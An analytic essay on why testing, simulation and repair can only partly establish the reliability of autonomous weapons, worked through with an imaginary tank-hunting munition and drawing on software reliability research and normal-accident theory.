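Because wars supply so little evidence, armed forces have to rely mainly on their own trials and choose which conditions to test. The munition's performance might depend on ten conditions, including light, weather, ground, season, flight height and type of vehicle. If each condition can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At 100 flights a day, a team would need 267 years to test each combination once, and a single flight would provide only weak evidence about how the munition performs in that combination.

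The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) therefore concludes that normal testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision. It calls for other ways to assure commanders that the system will be dependable in situations that may differ significantly from those tested.

Engineers can recover much of the loss by choosing combinations carefully. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairings to test. Each flight has a value for every condition, so it tests 45 pairings. No plan can cover all the pairings in fewer than 25 flights, but a well-designed one needs only a few dozen. If the munition always fails when a low sun coincides with snow, the plan will expose the fault.

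A plan of 50 test flights will probably miss a fault that appears only when four conditions each take a particular value. If each condition has five possible values, the fault appears in one of every 625 combinations, so the plan has at best about an 8% chance of including that combination by luck.

A different kind of designed experiment estimates how much each condition contributes to failure. If each condition has a separate effect, engineers have to estimate only one baseline, plus four differences for each of the ten conditions, for a total of 41 numbers. Allowing every pair of conditions to interact adds 720 more. With these 761 numbers, they could predict the failure rate for all 9,765,625 combinations, including those they never flew.

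The prediction depends on the munition performing about as well in an untried combination as it does in similar ones. This is often true of metal parts, which engineers can test under extra load and then trust under ordinary load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that it is not true of software. A small change in a digital system's input can cause a large change in its output, and its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from excessive stress of an identifiable kind. The munition may therefore fail in a combination where it was predicted to work.

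Designed experiments also give rare conditions a larger share of flights than they would have in use, which makes the experiments good at finding faults. Because of this oversampling, engineers can't put the raw number of successes into the formula for failure-free trials. They first have to weight each result by how often its conditions will occur in use, which requires a reliable operational profile.

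### What simulation adds

Each simulated trial takes few resources, so engineers can run many more of them. A computer that ran ten simulated flights a second could try all 9,765,625 combinations in about 11 days. Simulations could also include missions that nobody would stage with real people, such as an attack on a crowded road.

Simulation results describe a simulated munition in simulated conditions. To find out whether they hold for the real munition, engineers have to fly it in some of the same conditions and compare the results. Suppose a simulation predicts a failure rate of 0.1%, and the team then makes 299 real flights without a failure. This is consistent with the prediction, but it would also happen 22 times in 100 if the real rate were 0.5%, five times higher. To confirm 0.1% from real flights alone, the team would need 2,995 of them, which the simulation was meant to make unnecessary.

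Any further precision therefore comes from trusting the simulation in conditions where nobody has checked it. This may be reasonable for the munition's flight path, where the physics is well understood, but it is less reasonable for the appearance of a half-burnt lorry or for what a family does when it hears a drone overhead. Littlewood and Strigini identify a similar gap in mathematical proofs about software, which apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings rather than to the product in the real world.

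*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) argues from the history of driverless cars that real-world testing is essential for uncovering latent failure modes, faults that stay hidden until the right circumstances occur. Cummings, a professor of engineering who directs an autonomy and robotics centre, warns that developers of AI weapons who relied on simulation alone could make catastrophic oversights. She wants governments to invest in physical test ranges and shared methods of evaluation. Kalra and Paddock include simulation among the methods that could supplement test driving, but they expect uncertainty to remain.

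Simulation is more reliable for finding faults than for showing that none exist. When a simulated munition attacks a bus, engineers can recreate the scene on the range and see whether the real munition does the same, often in a handful of flights. They have no similarly easy way to confirm a million simulated successes.

### When the war differs from the tests

All of these methods give results only for the conditions that somebody tried or modelled. Waymo, for example, notes that none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles are almost no evidence about driving in snow. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities, saying that it needed to improve how the cars handled construction sites. The federal data showed no Phoenix crash related to freeway construction. The company acted before the problem caused harm there, but its huge mileage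 on city streets had not established how the cars would behave around roadworks on a freeway.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that failed after a small change in viewpoint. According to Defense One, the program first worked with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson estimated that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although it was confident that it was right 90% of the time. These were rough figures for one test, given at a public event, so they show how large the drop can be but can't establish how common the problem is.

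The most worrying possibility is that the tank-hunting munition's confidence scores stay high while its accuracy falls sharply. Raising the confidence threshold would then stop few of the mistakes, and the munition would have no internal sign that it was operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

Even when the tests have included every condition found in war, their average failure rate can be useless if those conditions occur in different proportions in battle. A munition might fail on 0.2% of flights in clear air and 12% of flights in smoke. If 95% of the test flights take place in clear air and the rest in smoke, the average failure rate is 0.79%, which is below a 1% limit. In a battle where half the flights pass through smoke, the same munition would fail on 6.1% of flights.

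Engineers can correct for this kind of shift if they kept separate results for clear air and smoke and know roughly how much smoke to expect, but they can't correct for a condition that never came up in testing. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably and harmfully in real conditions. This general warning applies to both Simpson's recogniser and the smoke example.

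### An enemy who looks for the untested case

An enemy has a reason to create the conditions in which the munition fails, whereas fog and snow occur regardless of their effect on it. The enemy will usually want the munition to ignore tanks, but a change intended to hide a tank could also lead the munition to attack something else.

A fault may cause a failure every time a certain rare combination of conditions occurs, and never otherwise. If the combination comes up by chance on one flight in 1,000, the munition's average failure rate is 0.1%, well within a 1% limit. There is a 74% chance that 299 test flights will not reveal the fault. An enemy who discovers the combination and can reproduce it at will may make the munition fail on nearly every flight against them.

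Commanders therefore need to know the highest failure rate an enemy could cause with its knowledge, time and money, rather than the average rate over past conditions. An enemy that finds one weakness can also tell all its units. Failures that were once scattered will then begin to occur together, so the trials can no longer be treated as independent.

Armed forces can ask a team of their own to play the enemy and search for weaknesses. The team's trials are likely to reveal more faults than the same number of random trials, because the team concentrates on the conditions that seem most likely to cause failure. If a skilled team searches for a month and finds no faults, it has shown only that the munition withstood the team's attempts. Testers cannot use the formula for random trials to calculate a failure probability from this result, because the team did not choose its attempts at random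 and the enemy will not choose the same ones.

Supporters of testing can fairly point out that enemies deceive human soldiers too, and that this has never been a reason to stop training them. A weakness may be hard to exploit, or the enemy may never find it. Tests are also still useful for rejecting weapons, because a bad result predicts behaviour in war more reliably than a good one. A munition that attacks 5 of every 100 buses on a quiet range is unlikely to do better when an enemy is trying to confuse it.

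Commanders could also watch for a sudden change and withdraw the weapon if they noticed it in time. Suppose an enemy's adaptation raises the rate of wrongful attacks to 20% of flights. The first will then come after about five flights on average. If investigators discover only one wrongful attack in ten, commanders will learn of one after about 50 flights on average, and by then the munitions will have made about ten.

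## What a repair does to reliability

After commanders withdraw a weapon that has attacked the wrong things, its engineers have to find the cause, change the weapon and show that the new version is better. Repairs usually make a machine more reliable, but each tends to bring a smaller gain than the last, because the faults that cause the most failures generally appear first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and evidence from the old version applies less well to the new one. All of this is harder when the fault is in a trained neural network than when it is in hand-written code.

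### One repair cycle

The US Defense Department has traditionally improved its systems by a process called "test, analyze, and fix", according to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015). After someone observes a failure, engineers reproduce it, diagnose its cause, change the design, retest it and release the new version.

Suppose the imaginary tank-hunting munition dives at a bus during a disarmed flight over a test range. The engineers see at once that it has failed, and they should be able to make it fail again. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) points out that a program that has failed on one combination of inputs, internal state and timing will always fail on it until somebody removes the fault. But to reproduce the failure, the engineers need a recording of that exact combination.

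The recorder survives tests on the range, but in war the munition usually destroys it along with the target. Sending the recording by radio is difficult. A camera that takes 30 one-megapixel pictures a second, at one byte per pixel, produces 240 megabits a second. A link that carried 2 megabits a second could send less than 1% of this, and the enemy might jam it. Compressing the pictures reduces the amount of data but discards fine detail, which may be what caused the classifier's error. The engineers could then end up with a blurred picture of a bus that the classifier labels correctly.

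If engineers can't reproduce a failure, they have to guess its cause, and they have no quick way to check the guess. Suppose a fault causes a failure on one flight in 100, and the engineers repair something unrelated. They still have a 61% chance of seeing no failure in the next 50 flights, and may conclude that the repair worked.

Tate and Sparrow, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, say in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018) that diagnosis takes longer for autonomous systems than for others. They imagine a system that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a threat. Even if engineers trace the problem to perception, they must still find out whether the algorithm, its training data or an ordinary coding bug is responsible. To do that, they need new instruments that record what the software is doing internally, which the manufacturer may refuse to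 allow for fear of losing trade secrets.

The repair may require changing the hardware, the software and the way soldiers use the weapon at the same time. Retesting the munition on the original scene shows only that it now handles that scene. The corrected version also has to reach the weapons in time. In 1991, a software correction for the Patriot air defence system arrived too late.

### How much of a fault a repair removes

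Engineers measure a repair's success by its fix effectiveness factor, the share of a fault's failure rate that the repair removes. The Department of Defense's handbook on managing reliability growth, *MIL HDBK 189C*, lists the factor among its basic terms. If a fault causes failures at rate λ and the factor is *d*, the rate after the repair is (1 − *d*)λ. A factor of 1 would mean a perfect repair, but ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, from a company that sells reliability software, says that a repair rarely eliminates a type of failure completely.

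Suppose the munition makes 18 wrongful dives in 1,000 disarmed flights. Ten are at buses in low sun, five are at tractors, and three have a cause that nobody can find. The engineers repair the bus and tractor faults and assume a factor of 0.8 for each. They expect 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 wrongful dives per 1,000 flights. If the true factor is 0.5, the expected number is 5 + 2.5 + 3 = 10.5.

ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* distinguishes the reliability a system demonstrated in its test from the reliability engineers project for it. In this example, the demonstrated failure rate is 1.8% and the projected rate is 0.6%. The projection depends on an effectiveness factor that the engineers may have chosen by judgment. To rule out the less favourable rate of 1.05% with 95% confidence, they would need 284 further flights without a failure. If the munition's true failure rate were 0.6%, it would have only an 18%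 chance of completing those flights without a failure.

Most methods for projecting reliability measure testing in hours, which does not suit a weapon that flies once. A dissertation by Hall (2008) develops methods for systems tested in separate trials. These methods estimate how reliable a system could become if engineers corrected the observed failures with a specified effectiveness.

### Growth curves

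Reliability growth is the fall in failure rate as engineers find and remove faults. According to the National Academies, planners in American defence programmes use growth models to plan testing, estimate the reliability a system has reached, and judge whether it is on course to meet its requirement before deployment.

The engineer James Duane noticed in the 1960s that when he plotted the cumulative failure rate of several kinds of equipment against total operating time, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains how Larry Crow turned this pattern into a statistical model at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. In the resulting Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by time *T* is

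kT^β

and the failure rate at that moment is

kβT^(β−1)

The constants *k* and β come from the test data. If β equals 1, the system is not improving, and if β is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent. With *k* = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, the average time between failures rises from 10 hours after 100 hours of testing to 100 hours after 10,000 hours, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much testing.

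Real software can improve about this slowly. Littlewood and Strigini, in their 1993 paper, used a growth model to analyse failures of a command and control system during testing:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The researchers who reported these figures had consistently seen the same diminishing returns in their other work. A fault that causes frequent failures tends to appear early, so engineers remove it early. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing one of them improves reliability less.

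Engineers can check a growth model's predictions against later failures. Littlewood and Strigini recommend comparing several models this way because no single one is accurate for every program. But a smooth curve can hide the effect of an individual repair, because most models either treat every repair as successful or average out the temporary setbacks.

The models also work only under certain conditions. ReliaSoft says that Crow-AMSAA tracks reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases, and can handle single-use items only when they are highly reliable and engineers conduct many trials. CSIAC (2013), a US Defense Department information centre, adds in its software reliability handbook that repairs made during a test may cause the data to fit the curve poorly. Engineers should not then use the curve to assess the latest version or to predict future reliability. This could easily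 happen to an army that updates a munition every few weeks.

### A limit on the failures that remain

Growth curves extend a past trend. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, written for Britain's nuclear industry, Bishop and Bloomfield start instead from the number of faults. They assume that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, and that engineers remove it perfectly after the first failure it causes, without affecting the other faults.

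Under these assumptions, a fault with rate λᵢ has probability exp(−λᵢT) of surviving *T* hours of testing. It can cause later failures only if it survives, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λᵢ·exp(−λᵢT). Adding the contributions of all the faults gives

expected failure rate after T hours = Σ λᵢ·exp(−λᵢT)

Faults with very high or very low rates contribute little. After 1,000 hours of testing, single faults with different rates would contribute as follows:

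| Failures per hour the fault causes | Chance it survives 1,000 hours | Expected contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.0000005 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00009 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 0.00001 |

The engineers have almost certainly found the fault in the top row. The one in the bottom row has almost certainly survived, but it hardly ever causes a failure. The contribution is largest when λᵢ = 1/T, as calculus confirms, and it then equals 1/(eT), where *e* is about 2.718. If the program began with *N* faults, its expected failure rate can't exceed

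N / (eT)

With 100 faults, the limit is about 0.037 failures an hour after 1,000 hours of testing and 0.0037 after 10,000. The limit is inversely proportional to testing time, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as much testing. To guarantee a rate of one failure in a million hours, the engineers would need about 37 million hours of testing, or 4,200 years of continuous testing with one copy. Careful design can also lower the limit, since starting with half as many faults halves it at every stage.

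The actual failure rate can be well below the limit, since it reaches the limit only if every fault has the same rate and that rate is 1/T. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over five orders of magnitude, the failure rate is about a quarter of the limit. It still falls only in inverse proportion to testing time. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, assumes a log-normal distribution of rates, as earlier research had suggested, and obtains a less pessimistic limit.

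To apply the formula, engineers have to estimate *N*. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that good practice at the time left fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code, and that the best project he knew of by name had achieved 0.04. A weapon with 1.7 million lines, the size of the F-22's software, would contain 1,700 faults at one per 1,000 lines and 68 at 0.04. After 10,000 hours of testing, the limit would be one failure every 16 hours in the first case and every 400 hours in the second.

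### When the assumptions fail

Engineers may not find the right fault the first time it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if each fault has to cause *d* failures before somebody corrects it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). Wrongful attacks that nobody discovers have the same effect. If investigators discover only one in ten, engineers take ten times as long, on average, to learn of each fault. The limit for 100 faults after 1,000 hours then rises from 0.037 to 0.37 failures an hour.

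The way people use the weapon may also change. If soldiers begin to use the munition in snow, its testing time in snow starts from zero, and faults that no earlier flight could trigger begin to cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to rise temporarily when this happens. The limit applies again once the weapon has spent enough time in every kind of use, which may never happen if an enemy keeps inventing new decoys.

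Researchers compared the theory with several sets of real failures. In one experiment, testers compared three programs written to the same specification and corrected each fault they found, 31 in all. Most of the times between failures were at least as long as the minimum the theory predicted. The one that fell far short came from a fault that a correction had introduced, but that fault had little effect on later reliability. Telephone switches in ordinary use sometimes ran for more than ten times the predicted minimum between failures. The switches did worse after companies installed them at new sites, perhaps because different customers triggered different faults.

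This is encouraging evidence for the theory, though the assumptions suit telephone switches better than weapons. Bishop and Bloomfield note that much of their data comes from industrial systems used in large numbers, where the assumptions are most likely to hold. They also had to guess the total number of faults in the switches, which they put at one and a half times the number already found.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

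The best-known data on rare faults come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. According to Ladkin, Adams analysed design errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980, and a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. In a munition flown for half an hour at a time, such a fault would appear on average about once in 88 million flights. IBM learned of these faults because it had many customers. If 5,000 of them each ran a program for a year, such a fault would appear about once.

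Littlewood and Strigini appear to give the same figure, but as a third of the faults, not a third of the reports. Ladkin concludes that statistical testing can find only those faults that cause at most two-thirds of a program's failures. This would not follow if the third refers to faults. Suppose a program has 99 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years and one that causes a failure every year. The first 99 are 99% of the faults, but together cause only about 2% of the failures.

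Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, also say that Adams found that a small proportion of hidden faults cause most failures in use. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's version better. It supports the test-and-repair argument, because engineers can remove much of the danger by correcting a few faults that appear early. But they have little hope of removing all the others by testing, and an enemy could exploit those that remain.

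The evidence is old and limited. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2020) calls Adams's data set tiny but values it as one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged customers for machine use. Without it, nobody can tell whether a fault is rare or the program was hardly used.

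The number of repairs a weapon has had is a poor measure of its reliability. Fenton and Neil describe a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in use. One explanation is that testers had examined those modules more thoroughly. A commander therefore can't tell from a long list of repairs alone whether a munition was badly built or well tested.

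### Repairs that introduce faults

Linger claims in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* that the worst errors in traditionally developed software usually came from fixes to other errors. He adds that it was not unusual for programmers to introduce new errors as fast as they corrected old ones. He gives no rate for these faulty repairs, and he was promoting a rival method, IBM's Cleanroom process. In that process, programmers check their code by mathematical reasoning before anyone runs it, instead of relying on repeated debugging.

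*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) had earlier reported figures for that method from a project whose programmers checked about half of the product mathematically. That half contained a quarter of the errors and caused less than 10% of the severe failures. Correcting an error in it took about a fifth as long as in the rest. The comparison comes from the method's inventors, and the two halves may have differed in difficulty, but it suggests that the way engineers design software can make repairs easier.

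A little arithmetic shows how much faulty repairs matter. If each repair introduces *b* new faults on average, engineers who start with 100 faults will eventually have to repair

100 + 100b + 100b² + … = 100 / (1 − b)

The total is 125 if one in every five repairs introduces a new fault, and 200 if one in every two does. If every repair introduces a fault, the work never ends, which is the situation Linger describes. Engineers can therefore make progress over many rounds even if a fair number of their repairs introduce new faults.

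This average treats all faults as equally serious. Littlewood and Strigini warn that in safety-critical software a bad repair can increase unreliability without limit, because the new fault may be far worse than the old one. Suppose engineers repair a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years, and there is one chance in 100 that they introduce a fault that causes a failure every year. The repair adds 0.01 expected failures a year and removes at most 0.0002, so they would do better to leave the fault alone. Adams had reached a similar conclusion about mature software, advising typical users to install most late fixes only after the defect had caused them a problem. Waiting is acceptable for a user of office software but much harder to justify when the defect might kill someone.

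Bishop and Bloomfield are less worried about new faults in the long run, because further testing tends to expose them too. However, a new fault is tested only from the repair that introduced it. If engineers introduce one after 900 hours of testing, it has run for only 100 hours by the 1,000-hour mark, and its possible contribution is ten times that of an original fault. By 10,000 hours the difference is about 10%. A munition whose makers update it every fortnight, as rapidly changing drones in Ukraine may require, might never run long enough for the difference to become small.

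### Repairing a trained network

An engineer who finds a fault in hand-written code can often describe it in a sentence. If longitude did cause the F-22s' problems at the date line, a programmer could have added one rule to correct the calculation, then searched for every other part of the program that used the result. The rule may still contain a mistake, but the programmer can usually trace where it could do damage.

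If the munition's classifier labels buses as tanks in low sun, the engineers might add pictures of buses in low sun to the training data and retrain the network, because it has no line of code for identifying buses that they could correct directly. Retraining changes numerical weights that the network also uses to recognise tanks, ambulances and everything else.

A toy classifier with two weights shows how a repair can cause a new error. It measures how barrel-like an object's outline is and how hot its engine appears, multiplies each measurement by 0.5, and adds the results. It labels anything that scores at least 0.6 as a tank. A bus with a pole on its roof measures 0.6 for outline and 0.7 for heat, so it scores 0.65 and is labelled a tank. To correct the mistake, the engineers reduce the weight for heat to 0.3, and the bus now scores 0.51. But a real tank under netting, which measures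 0.5 for outline and 0.8 for heat, falls from 0.65 to 0.49, so the classifier now misses it.

Engineers call such a failure a regression, because the change has broken something that worked before. In a real network, nobody can follow the effect of every weight on every possible picture. Tate and Sparrow observe that engineers cannot generally work out which inputs would lead a deep network to a given output. They add that, for all but the simplest missions, no theory predicts how well a system will perform from its algorithm and training data. Engineers therefore have to experiment, probably even after the weapon has entered service.

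An improvement in average accuracy can hide new errors. Suppose the old classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test pictures wrong and the retrained one gets 40 wrong. Retraining may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20 new ones. If those 20 pictures all show ambulances, the new version has a better score but is more dangerous near a hospital. Testers have to compare the two versions picture by picture to notice this.

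Retraining can also generalise better than hand-written rules. A few hundred well-chosen pictures of buses may help the network recognise thousands of buses it has never seen, whereas writing a separate rule for each picture would not.

The advantage depends on the errors having something in common. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if a program had an infinite number of infinitely small faults, testing and correction would leave its failure rate unchanged. A network's errors could come close to this. Suppose its 1% failure rate comes from 100,000 unrelated confusions, each with a one in 10 million chance of occurring on a given flight. In 1,000 flights, the engineers would expect to see ten. Correcting all ten perfectly would reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.9999%.

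Engineers can raise the score at which the munition attacks, or forbid flights in low sun, without changing the network. These repairs are easier to check because they can't make the munition attack an object it would have ignored from the same position. But they make the weapon less useful, and a munition that doesn't attack a bus may fly on and misidentify something else.

### How much old evidence survives a change

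Strictly speaking, every change to the software resets the count of successful trials to zero. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become highly confident that a repair has introduced no new fault is to run the new version for a long time without seeing one. If a munition had completed 2,995 flights without a failure, enough to show a failure rate below 0.1%, its engineers would have to repeat all of them after every change.

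Engineers try to keep some of the earlier test evidence after a repair. They use change-impact analysis to trace which parts of a system a change could affect. If they can establish that a change alters the munition's behaviour only in low sun, and a tenth of the flights took place in low sun, they can keep about 2,695 results and repeat only about 300 flights. This is reasonable for a small change to well-separated code, but much harder to defend for a retrained network, because new weights could change the output for any picture. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep the decision rules separate from the classifier, so that a change to one does not require a full new test series for the other.

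Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to check that nothing that used to work has broken. For a classifier this can take little work, because engineers can replay the recordings of all 2,995 flights through the new version in a laboratory. If it gives the same output for every picture, and nothing else has changed, the munition would have flown the same path and reached the same result, so the old flights still count as tests of the new version. If some outputs differ, the engineers have to judge whether the differences matter. The recording can't show what would have happened after the munition turned towards a different object, because it doesn't contain the pictures the camera would then have taken.

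But the recordings gradually lose their value as a test. Engineers who have used them to choose training data, or have rejected every version that failed on them, will end up with a classifier suited to those recordings. Its success on them is then weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. To measure reliability, the engineers need recordings or flights that played no part in the repair. Tate and Sparrow expect regression testing to continue throughout a system's development, and often after it enters service, so the engineers will keep needing new recordings or flights.

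Even new trials can mislead if the team keeps repairing and retesting until a version passes. Suppose the munition fails on 1% of flights and the repairs make no difference. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure, which the team would take as proof of a rate below 1%. If the team tests 20 versions, each on a new series of 299 flights, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. To keep the overall risk of a false pass below 5%, the team would have to plan for 20 attempts and require 597 flights without a failure from each version. A buyer who hears only about the version that passed cannot tell which standard the manufacturer should have met.

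## Software modules that interact in untested ways

Engineers who repair one part of a weapon also have to consider every other part that uses its output. Lin and colleagues expect untested interactions because teams of programmers write a robot's software and no single programmer knows all of it. They add that increasing complexity may lead to emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed. If they are right, a weapon may attack the wrong object even though each part has passed its tests.

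### What programmers do not know

This argument combines several problems that need different remedies. Individual programmers may not know the whole program, but that matters less than it seems to. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner either. A team can document how each part behaves, and software tools can find every place in a program that uses a particular number. Even someone who wrote an entire program alone may fail to foresee how two of its parts will interact.

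An unforeseen interaction is an effect of one part on another that the designers did not consider. Once they know about it, they can describe it, test for it and usually correct it, however large the program is.

Emergent behaviour belongs to a whole system rather than to any one part. Tate and Sparrow give traffic gridlock as an example. Another occurs when two people talking over a satellite link keep starting and stopping at the same moment. This takes only two speakers and a delay, so emergent behaviour does not require the "sheer complexity" that Lin and colleagues blame for it. It is not always surprising either, since traffic engineers expect gridlock.

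Lin and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot will learn, because if programmers could, they would program it in directly. This claim is too strong, because engineers can predict from tests that a trained network will recognise most tanks in similar pictures.

### Counting the interactions

A weapon with 50 software modules has 1,225 pairs of modules and 19,600 groups of three. If each module can be in any of five internal states, there are 30,625 cases to test for the pairs and 2,450,000 for the groups of three. Three modules can act in six different orders, which raises the number of cases for groups of three to 14.7 million, without counting differences in exact timing.

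Most of these cases are harmless, because most modules have nothing to do with each other. If each module exchanges data with only four others, there are 100 connected pairs, and a team could test them all thoroughly. But modules that exchange no data may still compete for memory, electrical power or processor time. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, mention a complex series of events on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft that led to a "priority inversion", in which an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one. Critical processes locked up as a result.

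### Three modules that meet their specifications

The imaginary tank-hunting munition illustrates how correct parts can combine into a wrongful attack. Suppose its tracker must number every visible outline and report its position to within two metres. When two outlines merge, the tracker keeps the older number. The classifier must label each picture within half a second and be correct at least 95% of the time. Under the fire-control rule, the munition attacks any numbered outline inside the permitted area if it has been labelled "tank" within the last second, with a score of at least 0.9. Guidance then locks on to whatever vehicle is at that position.

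| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The camera photographs a tank, which the tracker has numbered 7, and the classifier starts work on the picture |
| 0.2 | A bus drives between the camera and the tank, so the tracker merges the outlines and keeps the number 7 |
| 0.4 | The classifier reports that number 7 is a tank, with a score of 0.96 |
| 0.5 | The fire-control rule accepts the label, and guidance locks on to the bus |

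Every module met its specification. The classifier correctly labeled the photograph it received, and the tracker's position was accurate. The fault is that no specification requires number 7 to refer to the same vehicle from the time of the photograph until the attack.

Testing each module separately would be unlikely to expose this fault. The classifier's testers use still pictures, the tracker's testers measure positions, and the fire-control testers type in labels. Even a test flight with a passing bus could miss it. If the munition photographs the tank every five seconds, a bus that passes at a random moment has only a 10% chance of arriving in the half second when the fault can occur.

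### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents of this kind however well people run them. He focused on two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, and people have little chance to stop the sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling mistake rarely becomes a disaster. A nuclear power station is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that accidents in such systems were rare but normal.

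*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

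Scharre, then at the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that autonomous weapons are vulnerable for the same reasons. Their software is complex, and its modules act on each other's results much faster than a person could follow. He measures the danger by a system's "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person corrects it. If a weapon needs permission for each attack, its operator has a chance to stop it, but an autonomous weapon might keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. He also regards the Patriot system's shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003 as normal accidents.

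In war, autonomous weapons also interact with enemy machines, and neither side can inspect the other's software in advance. Scharre compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. An official report attributed the crash to an automated sale that finished in 20 minutes instead of several hours and set off other trading programs. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and the cause remains in dispute. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but no outside authority can halt the fighting in a war.

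The claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because any event with a fixed probability above zero becomes almost certain if people take the risk often enough. If a weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident on each mission, the chance of at least one in 10,000 missions is 63%. If the risk per mission is one in 100,000, the chance over the same number of missions is below 10%. Commanders have good reason to prefer the second weapon, even though both are almost certain to have an accident eventually.

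Scharre points out that designers often cannot accurately estimate the rate of such accidents, because nobody anticipated the interactions that cause them. Perrow added that safety devices can make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail.

### Organisations with few accidents

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. In the 1980s they began studying organisations that used hazardous, complex technology but had few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, encourage people to report small errors, and have several people check the same thing. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger on a carrier's deck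 can stop flight operations.

On this view, complexity and tight coupling raise the risk, but a good organisation can reduce it a great deal. The reply applies less well to autonomous weapons than to carriers. Sailors can correct small errors during an operation, but nobody can correct a munition that has lost its radio link, so the organisation has to prevent the error before launch or learn from it afterwards. Carrier crews also launch and land aircraft throughout peacetime, while most units will rarely use an autonomous weapon against a real enemy. The reply is more convincing for a ship's gun, which has a trained crew who can switch it off.

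The two theories are hard to test against each other because both allow for rare accidents. Researchers could compare units that use the same weapon but differ in training and in how they treat people who report errors. Accident rates should differ greatly between these units if high-reliability theory is right, and much less if Perrow is right, at least for accidents caused by unforeseen interactions.

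This comparison would need a lot of data. If ordinary units have one accident per 1,000 engagements, a well-run unit would need about 3,000 engagements without an accident to show that it does better.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so researchers can learn from them sooner. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied near misses involving American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of dangerous incidents, although there had been no accidental nuclear explosion, and judged that the evidence favoured Perrow. Investigators can also ask whether anyone knew of the fault beforehand. If people had reported it and nobody acted, a better organisation might have prevented the accident. If experts could not have foreseen the interaction even with plenty of time, Perrow's explanation is more plausible.

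### How many conditions a failure needs

Interactions look less alarming in records of software failures. Kuhn and colleagues counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure. In their example, a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, which counts as two conditions.

The researchers drew on several collections of real faults. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. The researchers also examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and again found no failure that needed more than six.

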